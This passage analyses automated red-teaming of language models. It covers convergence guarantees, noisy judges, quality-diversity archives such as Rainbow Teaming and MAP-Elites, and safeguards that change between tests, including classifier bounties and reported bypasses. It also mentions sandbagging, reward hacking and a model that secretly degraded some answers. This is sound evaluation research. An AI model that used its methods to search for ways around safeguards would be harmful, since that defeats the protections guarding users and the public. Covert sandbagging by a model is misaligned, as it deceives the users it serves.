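One remedy is to retest the leading prompts. A hundred new trials for each of the four lucky prompts add only 400 answers to the original 10,000. If passing requires at least five successes in the new hundred, a prompt with a 1% success rate passes about once in 290 retests, and one with a 10% success rate passes about 98% of the time. The tester should judge by the new trials alone, because the search selected these prompts partly for their luck in the old ones.

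Retesting doesn't recover good prompts that scored poorly by chance in their first trials. A prompt that works 10% of the time has only a 26% chance of two or more successes in its first ten trials. A tester who retests only prompts with at least two successes will therefore miss most such prompts on any one pass.

### What theory says about elitist search under noise

Noise in the scores can make the search fail to identify a good prompt it has found, or discard it. It doesn't affect the visiting guarantee that comes with one-step reach, because that guarantee doesn't depend on the scores.

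*Convergence Properties of Genetic Algorithms in a Wide Variety of Noisy Environments* (Nakama, 2009) extends the Markov chain analysis to this problem. The algorithm keeps the string with the best observed score, along with that score, and tests every other string again in each generation. The true quality of the preserved string can fall even though the best observed score never does. Nakama proves that the algorithm eventually finds an optimal string with probability one under one exact condition, and fails with probability one under another.

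The outcome of an endless search depends on the highest score each string could get by luck. If noise adds a random amount to every true value, always drawn from the same finite set, the best string also has the highest possible score, and the search will settle on it. But if the score counts successes in ten tries, any prompt that works at all can get a perfect ten, so a perfect score in an endless search doesn't identify the best prompt. In practice, though, a prompt that works 90% of the time gets a perfect ten in about one test in three, while one that works 1% of the time does so about once in 10^20 tests.

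Another approach is to ignore small differences in score. *A Partial Order Approach to Noisy Fitness Functions* (Rudolph) assumes that no score is wrong by more than a known amount a. One solution then counts as better than another only if its observed score is more than 2a higher, since a smaller lead could be due to noise. If any set of offspring can arise from any set of parents with some minimum probability, the whole population eventually enters a set of near-optimal solutions and stays there. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and a = 0.05, a prompt needs a lead of more than 0.10 to count as better. The final population's observed scores then lie within 0.15 of the true optimum, and its true scores could be up to 0.20 below that optimum.

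Repeated tests can narrow the range of possible true values. If the errors are spread evenly between −a and a, 19 tests of the same solution reduce this range to a tenth of its original width on average. The method is hard to apply to success rates because a prompt that works 1% of the time could succeed in all ten trials. The largest possible error is therefore close to 1, and no lead would be big enough. A tester must then accept some risk of error and use a threshold such as five successes in a hundred trials.

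*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* calls retesting the best prompt at every comparison re-evaluation, and notes that it requires extra tests. Antipov and Doerr (2024) proved in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that re-evaluation can also harm the search on a standard test problem. In that problem, the score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of n bits, so 11011 scores 2. With probability q, noise flips one random bit before the algorithm reads the score. The search holds one string and replaces it if a mutant scores at least as well.

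If the search stores the score of its current string, mutation flips one bit at a time and q is below 1, the average time to find the optimum and score it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

For n = 100 and q = 0.1, the formula gives about 13,600 steps, compared with 10,000 without noise. If the search instead retests its current string at every comparison, the average time grows exponentially with n at the same noise rate, according to an earlier result that Antipov and Doerr cite.

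Each time a good string is retested, it may score low by chance and be replaced by a worse one. Storing scores prevents this. A stored score that is too high does limited damage, because the search can correct the error by finding a string whose true score is that high.

This correction may not be available in a jailbreak search. If a prompt gets a lucky score above the true success rate of every prompt the search can reach, only another lucky result can displace it. Antipov and Doerr expect their finding to extend to other problems where mutation typically changes scores more than noise does. A tester can reasonably use stored scores to guide the search, as long as they retest prompts before deciding which to report. Stored scores can also go out of date when the target model changes.

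### When the score measures something else

Sampling more answers reduces sampling error, but it can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. EvoRefuse aims to maximise the probability of a refusal, but it maximises a surrogate, an easier quantity to work with. The prompt that scores best on the surrogate may not be the one most likely to be refused.

Averaging logarithms can reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose the classifier gives all ten answers to prompt A a refusal probability of 0.65. For prompt B, it gives nine answers 0.99 and one answer 0.01:

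| Prompt | Average refusal probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| B | 0.89 | −0.47 |

Without the confidence term, A scores higher than B, even though B has the higher average probability of refusal. A single helpful answer lowers B's score so much because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number.

Wu and colleagues chose this surrogate because they found that estimating the refusal probability directly was numerically unstable. Their direct estimate multiplies the classifier's output by the probability of each sampled answer, which was around 10^−203 in a typical case. That multiplication is unnecessary because likely answers already appear more often in the sample. A plain average of the classifier's outputs estimates the refusal probability without the instability. Logarithms are still useful early in a search because they magnify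 small differences between prompts that the target almost never refuses.

The score also departs from the derivation by keeping the confidence term but dropping the entropy term, which measures how varied the target's answers are. Wu and colleagues drop it as roughly constant. But when the target samples at temperature 1 without truncation, the entropy equals minus the average log-probability of an answer, so the two terms would cancel exactly. Without the entropy term, the confidence term adds a preference for prompts with predictable answers, though its small weight limits the effect.

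A high score also indicates a real failure only if the prompt is harmless, and the program relies on GPT-4o to judge that. Harmful prompts that GPT-4o wrongly passes tend to score well, because the target model is right to refuse them, so the search favours prompts that were misjudged. Human annotators rated about 93% of the final prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. By their ratings, refusing roughly a dozen of the 582 prompts was not a mistake, and about 29 more were open to dispute.

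### Errors by the judge

Jailbreak searches depend on a judge in the same way, and its errors matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, August 2026), a review of automated security testing, describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most turned out to be refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

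They work through an example with rates they consider realistic for simple pattern matching. The judge recognises 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) but also flags 30% of failures (its false-positive rate), and 5% of attempts really succeed. A second judge then checks only the flagged answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. For 1,000 attempts, the expected numbers are:

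| | Attempts | Flagged by the first judge | Confirmed by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real jailbreaks | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Failed attempts | 950 | 285 | 29 |
| Share that are real | 5% | 14% | 57% |

With one judge, only about 14% of reported jailbreaks are real. Adding a second judge raises this to 57%, but the two together miss about 12 of the 50 real jailbreaks. The calculation assumes the judges make their mistakes independently. Noumi and colleagues warn that two judges made by prompting the same underlying model tend to misjudge the same answers, so a second judge of this kind adds little or nothing. They recommend a judge from a different provider or one that uses a different kind of evidence.

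Repeated trials with a threshold can also help. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts always work and the other 950 never do. The tester samples ten answers per prompt, uses only the first judge and reports a prompt if that judge flags at least seven of them. If the judge's errors are independent across answers, the tester reports about 49 of the real jailbreaks and 10 of the other prompts, so 83% of the reports are correct.

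Errors are unlikely to be that independent, because answers to the same prompt often resemble each other. If a prompt makes the target quote the harmful phrase in every refusal, the judge may flag all ten answers, and would flag a hundred more. The judge flags only about 66% of the answers to a real jailbreak that works 60% of the time, counting both correct and false flags, so the search ranks that jailbreak below the prompt that produces only refusals. Under Rudolph's conditions, an elitist search is then guaranteed to find the prompt with the highest judge score, whether or not it is a jailbreak.

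Some answers can't be scored, for example because the provider blocked them or the connection failed. Noumi and colleagues report that testing programs routinely record these as failed attacks. They expect this to hide the most serious cases, since a block or a cut-off answer may mean the attack was working. Their remedy is to report such answers as a separate category.

A person can catch errors that automated judges share, and a second judge leaves fewer answers for that person to read. In the example with 1,000 attempts, someone would have to read 330 answers after the first judge but only about 67 after the second. Those 67 don't include the jailbreaks that the judges missed, so the tester also needs to check a random sample of the answers they rejected.

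## Archive-based red-teaming: finding every vulnerability instead of the best one

Rudolph's convergence theorems guarantee finding only a single optimum, but a tester wants every failure, because a developer who fixes only the worst one leaves the others in place. If the search space is finite and the search can get from any prompt to any other in one step, it eventually submits every prompt under any selection rule. The tester therefore needs to log the prompts that worked rather than look for a better optimum.

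But a log contains only the prompts that the search tried, and with a limited budget, selection largely determines which prompts those are. Archive-based searches use selection to spread their queries over many kinds of prompt.

### What a small population forgets

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews TwoMax, a test problem with two equally good solutions. A string of n bits scores the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the best strings are all ones and all zeros. The algorithm keeps a small population, mutates a random member by flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and then drops the worst string.

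Suppose n is 20 and the search reaches all zeros first. About 36% of mutations change nothing, so copies of this string soon replace all the others, including any that were approaching all ones. From then on, only a mutation that flips all 20 bits at once can produce the other optimum, which takes about 10^26 steps on average, as on the trap function. Sudholt shows more generally that if the population is small enough relative to n, the expected time to find both optima is at least of order n^n.

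Banning duplicates barely helps, because the population fills with strings that contain a single 1, and the expected time to find both optima is still at least of order n^(n−1). Letting each offspring compete only with its own parent works much better. Each member of the population then climbs separately and is equally likely to end at either optimum, so a population of ten finds both with a probability of at least 99.8%. Ten independent runs of a search that keeps one string would do as well.

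### One prompt per category

In quality-diversity algorithms, solutions compete only with others in the same category. The best-known of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. The tester chooses some features of a solution and divides their possible values into a grid. At each step, the algorithm picks a random solution from the grid, mutates it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It keeps the new solution if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, which the new one replaces.

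*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use this approach to attack language models. Its main grid combines ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack, so it holds at most 100 prompts. The method chooses a target cell before it writes a prompt, and favours cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit the target cell, and a second model judges whether the new prompt draws a more unsafe answer than the cell's current prompt. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two less robust models.

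The search also used stored prompts as starting points for other cells. It did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or mutated prompts only within their own cells.

### What selection has to keep

Rudolph's paper on partially ordered sets provides a guarantee for this kind of search. In a partial order, some pairs of solutions are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other. Suppose a tester scores each prompt for two kinds of harm:

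| Prompt | First kind of harm | Second kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A and B both beat C, but neither beats the other. The goal is the set of solutions that no other solution beats.

How much of this set the search finds depends on selection. Suppose mutation has one-step reach, and selection keeps a single parent until an offspring beats it. The parent will eventually be a member of the set, but the search may then keep A forever and reject B every time B appears.

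To collect the whole set, selection must keep every solution that no other beats, so the population must be able to grow. Rudolph proves that a method of this kind, which generalises one that Peschel and Riedel proposed in 1977, finds the whole set with probability one. The guarantee covers every unbeaten combination of scores, so if two prompts have identical scores, it only ensures that the search finds one of them.

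A grid fits this theory if prompts in different cells are incomparable and, within a cell, a prompt with a higher score beats one with a lower score. The unbeaten prompts are then the best ones in each cell. The archive eventually holds all of them if the search can reach any prompt in one step, the space of prompts is finite and the scores are exact. With only one cell, this is the ordinary search for a single best prompt. If every prompt has its own cell, no prompt beats any other, so the archive keeps every prompt the search tries.

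Without one-step reach, a grid removes only some of the obstacles. A low-scoring prompt survives if its cell is empty, and the search can then mutate it into something better. If the cell is occupied, the new prompt must outscore the one already there, so selection within each cell is still greedy.

### How long the cells take to fill

Once a prompt has landed in a cell, the cell stays full, because the algorithm only replaces one occupant with another. Every cell therefore fills with probability one if each empty cell has at least some fixed positive chance d of receiving a prompt at every step. If there are m cells and the search tests one prompt per step, the average time to fill them all is at most

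(1/d) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m).

The sum arises because the chance of filling a new cell is at least d times the number of cells still empty. Similarly, Rudolph's proof for partially ordered sets uses the fact that the chance of adding a member to the set is at least a constant times the number still missing.

The formula is exact when every step fills a random cell and all cells are equally likely. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random coupons a person needs to complete a set. For 100 cells, d is 1/100 and filling the grid takes an average of 100 × 5.187, or about 519 draws. On average, the first 50 cells take about 69 draws and the last cell takes 100. For a 95% chance of filling the grid, the tester needs about 750 draws.

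Now suppose that one cell has a 10^−9 chance of being filled on each draw and the other 99 are equally likely. Those 99 fill after about 513 draws on average, but the rare cell takes about a billion, so the grid stays 99% full for nearly all of that time. A tester who stops after 15,000 queries has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of having filled the last cell. The results would almost certainly look the same if no operator could produce a prompt for that cell.

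Rainbow Teaming reduces this problem by choosing the target cell first, so every cell has a positive chance of being chosen. The rewriting model must still produce a suitable prompt, and the method doesn't use a classifier to check that the prompt belongs in the cell.

The calculation also covers only whether each cell receives some prompt. To apply it to working jailbreaks, d has to be the chance of producing one in a given cell, which is zero if the cell contains none.

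### A grid with 216 cells

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) tested four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies (such as role-play and appeals to authority), six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length.

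The program varies a short description of the attack, including a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona, and builds the prompt from templates around one generic request. Each run tested 30 prompts per generation for 30 generations, or 20 for Devstral. The judge was a simple rule that looked for refusal phrases. In a sample of 50 answers, it misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals.

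The highest score was 1.0 for Devstral, 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 (an ambiguous answer) for Claude. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped filling new ones around generation 20. Mitra takes this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough for the search space.

The plateau is weak evidence about the 180 empty cells. If all cells had been equally likely, 900 random draws would have left only about three empty. The empty cells must therefore be much less likely to be filled than the others, or impossible to fill. Some are probably impossible, because when the request is always the same, the strategy and encoding largely determine the prompt's length.

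The tester might have done better to work through a list of every combination. There are 6 × 7 × 6 = 252 combinations of main strategy, optional second strategy and encoding, ignoring personas and smaller details, so 900 queries are enough to test each one three times. This would satisfy even the budget reading of the guarantee for those combinations, but not for prompts that the templates can't express.

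A filled cell doesn't imply a successful attack. The first prompt to reach an empty cell stays there even if the target refuses it, and none of the cells filled for Claude held a prompt that made it comply. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore reports both coverage, the share of cells that hold any prompt, and the QD-score, the sum of all the scores in the archive. The QD-score is also ambiguous, because an archive of 100 prompts that all score 0.4 has the same total as one with 40 complete successes and 60 complete failures.

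### How much repeated runs differ

A follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), used a larger budget of 10,000 prompts per run and a grid of 288 cells, with harm category replacing prompt length as one of the axes. It tested four generations of Google's Gemma models, with three runs each. Even so, one run ended with no prompts in one of the harm categories.

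The share of stored prompts that worked against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% across runs. For copyright violations by Gemma 4, the three runs had success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. The category has 36 cells, so two runs produced one working prompt each and the other produced 25.

The models answered at temperature 0, and the same judge scored every run. If each archive had held the best prompt for every cell, the runs should have had nearly the same success rates. At least some runs therefore stopped far short of the optimum the theorem guarantees. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a larger judge model confirmed only 5 of the 10 copyright successes it checked.

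### Proved running times for MAP-Elites

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) analyses an archive with one cell for each possible number of ones in an n-bit string. It proves that MAP-Elites fills every cell in an average time of order n² log n, however the strings are scored. The search can move easily between neighbouring cells because it only has to flip one bit. For 20 bits, the proof gives an average of at most about 8,000 steps.

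This also makes the trap function easy. The best string, all ones, is alone in its cell, so the search finds it as soon as it fills that cell. For the same reason, it finds both optima of TwoMax.

The result depends on the grid matching the problem. Bossek and Sudholt point out that the proof fails if someone swaps the meaning of zeros and ones at some positions. If the swap gives the best string ten ones, that string shares a cell with 184,755 others. The cell then fills quickly, but the search may take far longer to find the best string in it. They note that finding the best solution in every cell can take exponential time.

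Fewer categories can also make the grid slower to fill. Suppose the score is the number of ones in a 19-bit string. The average time to fill the grid is at most about 7,100 steps with 20 cells, one for each possible score, but more than 100,000 with four cells that each cover five scores. The search keeps the string with the most ones in each cell, so to reach the cell for zero to four ones, it usually has to start from a string with nine ones and flip five of those ones to zeros at once.

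Other proofs cover classical optimization problems. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that has the same population size and mutation rule but lets all solutions compete. On some instances, MAP-Elites finds a reasonably good solution in polynomial time, while the other algorithm takes exponential time. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studies finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, with one cell per pair. It also cites earlier work on the knapsack problem.

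| Problem | What MAP-Elites finds | Average steps (order of growth) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score on n-bit strings | One string for each number of ones | n² log n | Bossek and Sudholt |
| Cheapest network that connects n points, chosen from m links | The optimum | n²m | Bossek and Sudholt |
| Best choice of up to r out of n items, with diminishing returns | At least 63% of the best value | n²(log n + r) | Bossek and Sudholt |
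| Cheapest collection of sets that covers m elements | At most ln m + 1 times the lowest cost | Polynomial | Qian and colleagues |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of n points | All of them | At most n⁴ with mutation alone, n³ log n with well-matched recombination | Dang and colleagues |

The shortest-path result is the closest to what a red team wants, because it covers the best solution in every cell. The result holds because the first part of a shortest path is also a shortest path. Once the search has solved one cell, adding a single link can solve another, and the chance of adding the right link has a known minimum.

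None of these problems involves text. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a prompt from one category often helps produce a prompt for another category, but this tendency doesn't provide the minimum probability that a running-time proof needs.

### One example per cell

An archive with a working jailbreak in every cell still covers only a tiny part of the search space. If 10^100 possible prompts were spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell would contain 10^98 prompts, and the archive would hold only one from each. The archive also discards working prompts. For example, if a search finds 5,000 jailbreaks, a 100-cell archive keeps at most 100, so a tester who wants the rest also needs the search log.

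Different cells in the archive may hold the same weakness. Rainbow Teaming normally rejects a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. By the archive's own measure, the search had improved, even though it was reusing the same effective prompts in many cells.

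In another experiment, the researchers generated 15 archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives then fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search over the same grid reached a success rate of 39%. Some of the new jailbreaks may have arisen from the training itself, but the old archives had clearly not captured every vulnerability in the cells they had filled.

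### Failures that have no cell

Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed, predefined categories as a limitation of their method. A kind of failure that nobody has thought of has no cell of its own. The search may still find an example, but it will go in another category's cell, where a higher-scoring prompt can replace it.

A list of categories is nonetheless better than none. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, tested GPT-OSS-20B for six kinds of failure, including reward hacking, data exfiltration and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The search normally had to find failures in at least 80% of the categories, which in practice means five of the six. The researchers then relaxed this requirement and finally removed it:

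| Required coverage | Vulnerabilities found | Categories with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| 50% | 46 | 4 of 6 |
| None | 44 | 2 of 6 |

Without the requirement, the total fell by only 6%, but four categories were missing. A tester who looked only at the total would hardly have noticed. But a category counts as covered once one prompt in it passes a threshold, so "6 of 6" could mean as few as six working prompts.

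Some programs add new possibilities to test as they run. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that take over its behaviour. The program maps how such text could lead to harmful actions and updates the map after each test. It covered 98.4% of the agents' tools and all of their environments. This coverage can be measured because a developer can list the tools and environments. No such list exists for the ways an agent might misuse them, and the program does not treat failed attacks as proof of security.

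The search can also form its own categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) grouped similar prompts into "species" and compared two measures of similarity and two methods of grouping, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts for each of the four combinations. One measure kept most topics apart, while the other, combined with one of the grouping methods, put prompts on different topics into a few large species. In all four combinations, the highest-scoring prompts became more alike in meaning as the search went on, and having more species didn't reliably prevent this. Species also can't show which kinds of prompts the search has missed, because a species forms only after the search has found some of its members.

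## Target models that change during the search

The guarantees so far assume a stationary target, whose response probabilities stay the same throughout the search. Developers often break this assumption because they look for failures in order to fix them. Each fix changes the scores that guide the search, and the prompts that the search has stored may no longer work.

### A search followed by a repair

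*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures and repairs what failed. It tests Qwen3-1.7B, which answers users, together with a reward model, which scores answers during training so that Qwen3-1.7B learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model scores harmful answers highly, further training makes Qwen3-1.7B worse.

A third model writes the test prompts by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer to each prompt. A judge rates the first model's own answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. The test can therefore reveal a fault in either model or both. Each success makes the search more likely to choose the same items again, as well as related ones, and can raise an item's weight by up to 40%.

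Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the cases it misjudged. They then use the corrected reward model to retrain the target model on the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. If they reversed the order, the faulty reward model would guide the target model's retraining.

The search produced 4,000 samples in nine hours, and 63.5% of them exposed failures. Repairing the system took four hours, after which a second round of testing found failures at a rate of 4.3%.

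### Why the first proof doesn't cover the second search

Let f1(x) be the probability that the original model fails on prompt x, and f2(x) the same probability for the repaired model. A convergence proof for the first search applies only to f1. Even if that search ran forever and found every prompt with a high f1, there could be prompts with a low f1 and a high f2, because retraining can change a model's answers to any prompt.

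In the experiment, training the model against harmful answers also changed its answers to harmless questions. It wrongly refused 7% of a set of harmless prompts before the repair and 10% after it. The share reached 19% when Liang and colleagues left out the training data meant to prevent unnecessary refusals. The second search can have its own guarantee only if it meets the conditions again on f2.

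The fall from 63.5% to 4.3% also does not measure the share of vulnerabilities that the repair removed. The discovery rate depends mostly on the failures the search produces most often, which also make up most of the repair data. Suppose a search triggers one flaw in half of its attempts and each of 1,000 other flaws once in a million attempts. Fixing the first flaw cuts the discovery rate from 50.1% to 0.1% but leaves the other 1,000 in place.

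Liang and colleagues report that the remaining failures were of a different kind, often involving complex reasoning or requests where it is debatable whether an answer would be harmful. They argue that eliminating these would make the model refuse too much. They also acknowledge that the search covers only single text messages and depends on its lists of ingredients. If no combination of ingredients can produce a particular jailbreak, the search could not have found it in either round.

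### Filters that changed between tests

Commercial systems also change between tests. A well-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. For the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

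The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version with different underlying models and new rules. In automated tests, this version refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. The 3,000 hours of human testing therefore apply only to the prototype.

A public demonstration followed, scheduled for 3 to 10 February 2025 according to the technology news site The Decoder. The filters held for five days, but four of the 339 participants eventually passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

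Fixing a programming error in the software around a filter can also change the target, even if the model and the filter stay the same. In the earlier test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on an error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report human tests of four successive systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

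| Filter design | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, then a filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

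The first system was probably weaker than the later ones, but the last improvement could easily be due to chance. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce at most one vulnerability almost half the time. The questions and rewards also changed over the same period. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

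Such filters now change within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later, after the US government imposed export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

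In August, Anthropic loosened a different filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. A search that began at the June launch and moved to the new model that month would have faced at least four different targets.

### What happens to stored prompts

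An elitist search keeps its best prompt until another one scores higher. Suppose the best prompt worked 90% of the time, but a repair to the target model stops it from working at all. If the search still uses the old score, it will keep that prompt and discard a new one that works 30% of the time, even though the new one exposes a real vulnerability.

Antipov and Doerr's result on noisy scores supports storing scores rather than retesting repeatedly, but it applies to a problem that stays fixed. A reasonable compromise is to store scores while the target stays the same and retest the stored prompts after each change. Retesting an archive of 100 prompts with ten answers each takes 1,000 queries. How much else needs retesting depends on what changed.

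New weights can raise or lower the success rate of any prompt, so a tester who wants full coverage has to treat the whole search space as untested. The old archive is still a sensible place to start, because the new model may share many weaknesses with the old one.

A new filter has more predictable effects if it only blocks answers and everything else stays the same. Adding one can't make a failed prompt succeed, so only the old successes need retesting. If a filter is removed, the old successes still work, but prompts that the search discarded may now work too. A retrained filter can block some old successes and also let through some prompts that failed before.

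Some filters also change which model answers. When the new cybersecurity filter blocked a request to Fable 5, the system notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the notice would record the older model's answer as Fable 5's. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about training language models, without telling the user. A tester can't tell which scores such a hidden change has affected. Anthropic soon replaced this practice with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

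Sampling settings can change success rates even if the weights and filters stay the same. For example, if a stored prompt works only when the model chooses an unlikely token, lowering the temperature can make the prompt fail so often that it no longer counts as a vulnerability. Changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can also raise or lower success rates.

Responses to the tester differ from the other changes because the search itself triggers them. Anthropic's safeguards include reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, and a provider that finds such a pattern may ban the account. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a permanent ban. The search then has about a 0.1% chance of ever finding the flaw, whereas without bans it would eventually find it with probability one. The stored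 prompts may still work for other users, but the banned tester can't check them. A developer can exempt authorised testers from bans, but their results then don't reflect the protection that bans provide.

### When a changing target still allows a guarantee

A search can be certain to find a vulnerability even if the target keeps changing. Let d_k be the chance that step k finds it, given everything that has happened so far and given that the search hasn't found it yet. Suppose first that these chances are known in advance. The probability of still having missed it after K steps is

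(1 − d_1) × (1 − d_2) × ... × (1 − d_K) ≤ e^(−(d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_K)),

because 1 − d is never greater than e^(−d). If the sum of the chances grows without limit, the probability of missing the vulnerability tends to zero. If the sum stays finite and no single step is certain to succeed, the product stays above zero, so the search may miss the vulnerability forever.

In practice, the chances may depend on random events, such as which failures the search finds first and how the developer repairs them. An extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, shows that if the sum of these chances is infinite with probability one, the search finds the vulnerability with probability one. This requires neither a stationary target nor a Markov chain.

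For example, suppose each release of a model allows 100,000 queries, and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance of finding it during one release is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^100,000, or about 9.5%. What happens over many releases depends on how the chance per query changes:

| Chance per query in release n | Found by release 1 | By release 10 | By release 100 | In the limit |
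|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^−6 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Falls as 10^−6/n | 9.5% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Halves with every release | 9.5% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

When the chance halves with each query, the sum over all queries is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 0.2, so the probability of ever finding the flaw is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If there were fifty such flaws, the search would find about nine on average and never find the rest.

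When the chance falls as 1/n, the sum is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, so the probability of discovery approaches 100%. But the sum grows so slowly that it takes about 575 releases to reach a 50% chance of discovery, which is 48 years at one release a month, and almost six trillion releases to reach 95%.

A tester can't easily tell which pattern applies. Cunningham and colleagues report discovery rates that fell from 18.7 to 5.1 per million over four systems, but the counts are so small that the drop fits both a 1/n decline and repeated halving. These rates are also for finding any high-risk vulnerability, and the chance of finding one particular flaw could change quite differently.

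More queries can make up for a falling chance per query. If the number of queries doubles whenever the chance per query halves, the search keeps its 9.5% chance of finding the flaw in each release and eventually finds it with probability one. However, the eleventh release alone requires 102 million queries.

All of this assumes the flaw survives from one release to the next. If a developer happens to remove it, its chance of discovery drops to zero and the search may never find it. Missing it does no harm in later releases, but an attacker could have used the flaw before it was removed. New releases can also add vulnerabilities. As long as they keep doing so, even a complete list will become incomplete, so a guarantee of finding every vulnerability in finite time can't hold across releases.

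### Finding a vulnerability and keeping it

Rudolph's 1998 survey applies the same lemma to algorithms whose operators change over time while the score stays fixed. At each step, a population without the optimum has some chance of finding it, and a population with the optimum has some chance of losing it. If the chances of finding it add up to infinity over all steps and the chances of losing it add up to a finite number, the population eventually keeps the optimum permanently.

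These conditions can conflict. One early attempt gradually lowered the mutation rate so that the population would stop losing its best string. Rudolph points out that this reduces the chance of finding the optimum at the same rate, so the two sums are either both finite or both infinite. A later approach succeeded by keeping the mutation rate constant and gradually making selection stricter, as in simulated annealing.

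A changing target adds another way to lose a result, because a repair can stop a prompt from working even if the search never deletes it. If every release has at least a 10% chance of disabling the stored prompt, these chances add up to infinity over endless releases, and no search can keep a working prompt forever. For a developer, this is a sign that repairs work. A tester needs only the condition for finding a vulnerability to hold, because finding it once is enough to report it.

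### How fast a target may move

The conditions above don't show how long a search needs to find a target that changes. Stefan Droste began the mathematical study of this question in 2002 with a simple problem. A search looks for a hidden string of n bits, and each guess is scored by the number of bits it gets right. At each step, with probability p, one random bit of the hidden string flips. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), the average time to find the string is polynomial in n only if p is at most of order log(n)/n.

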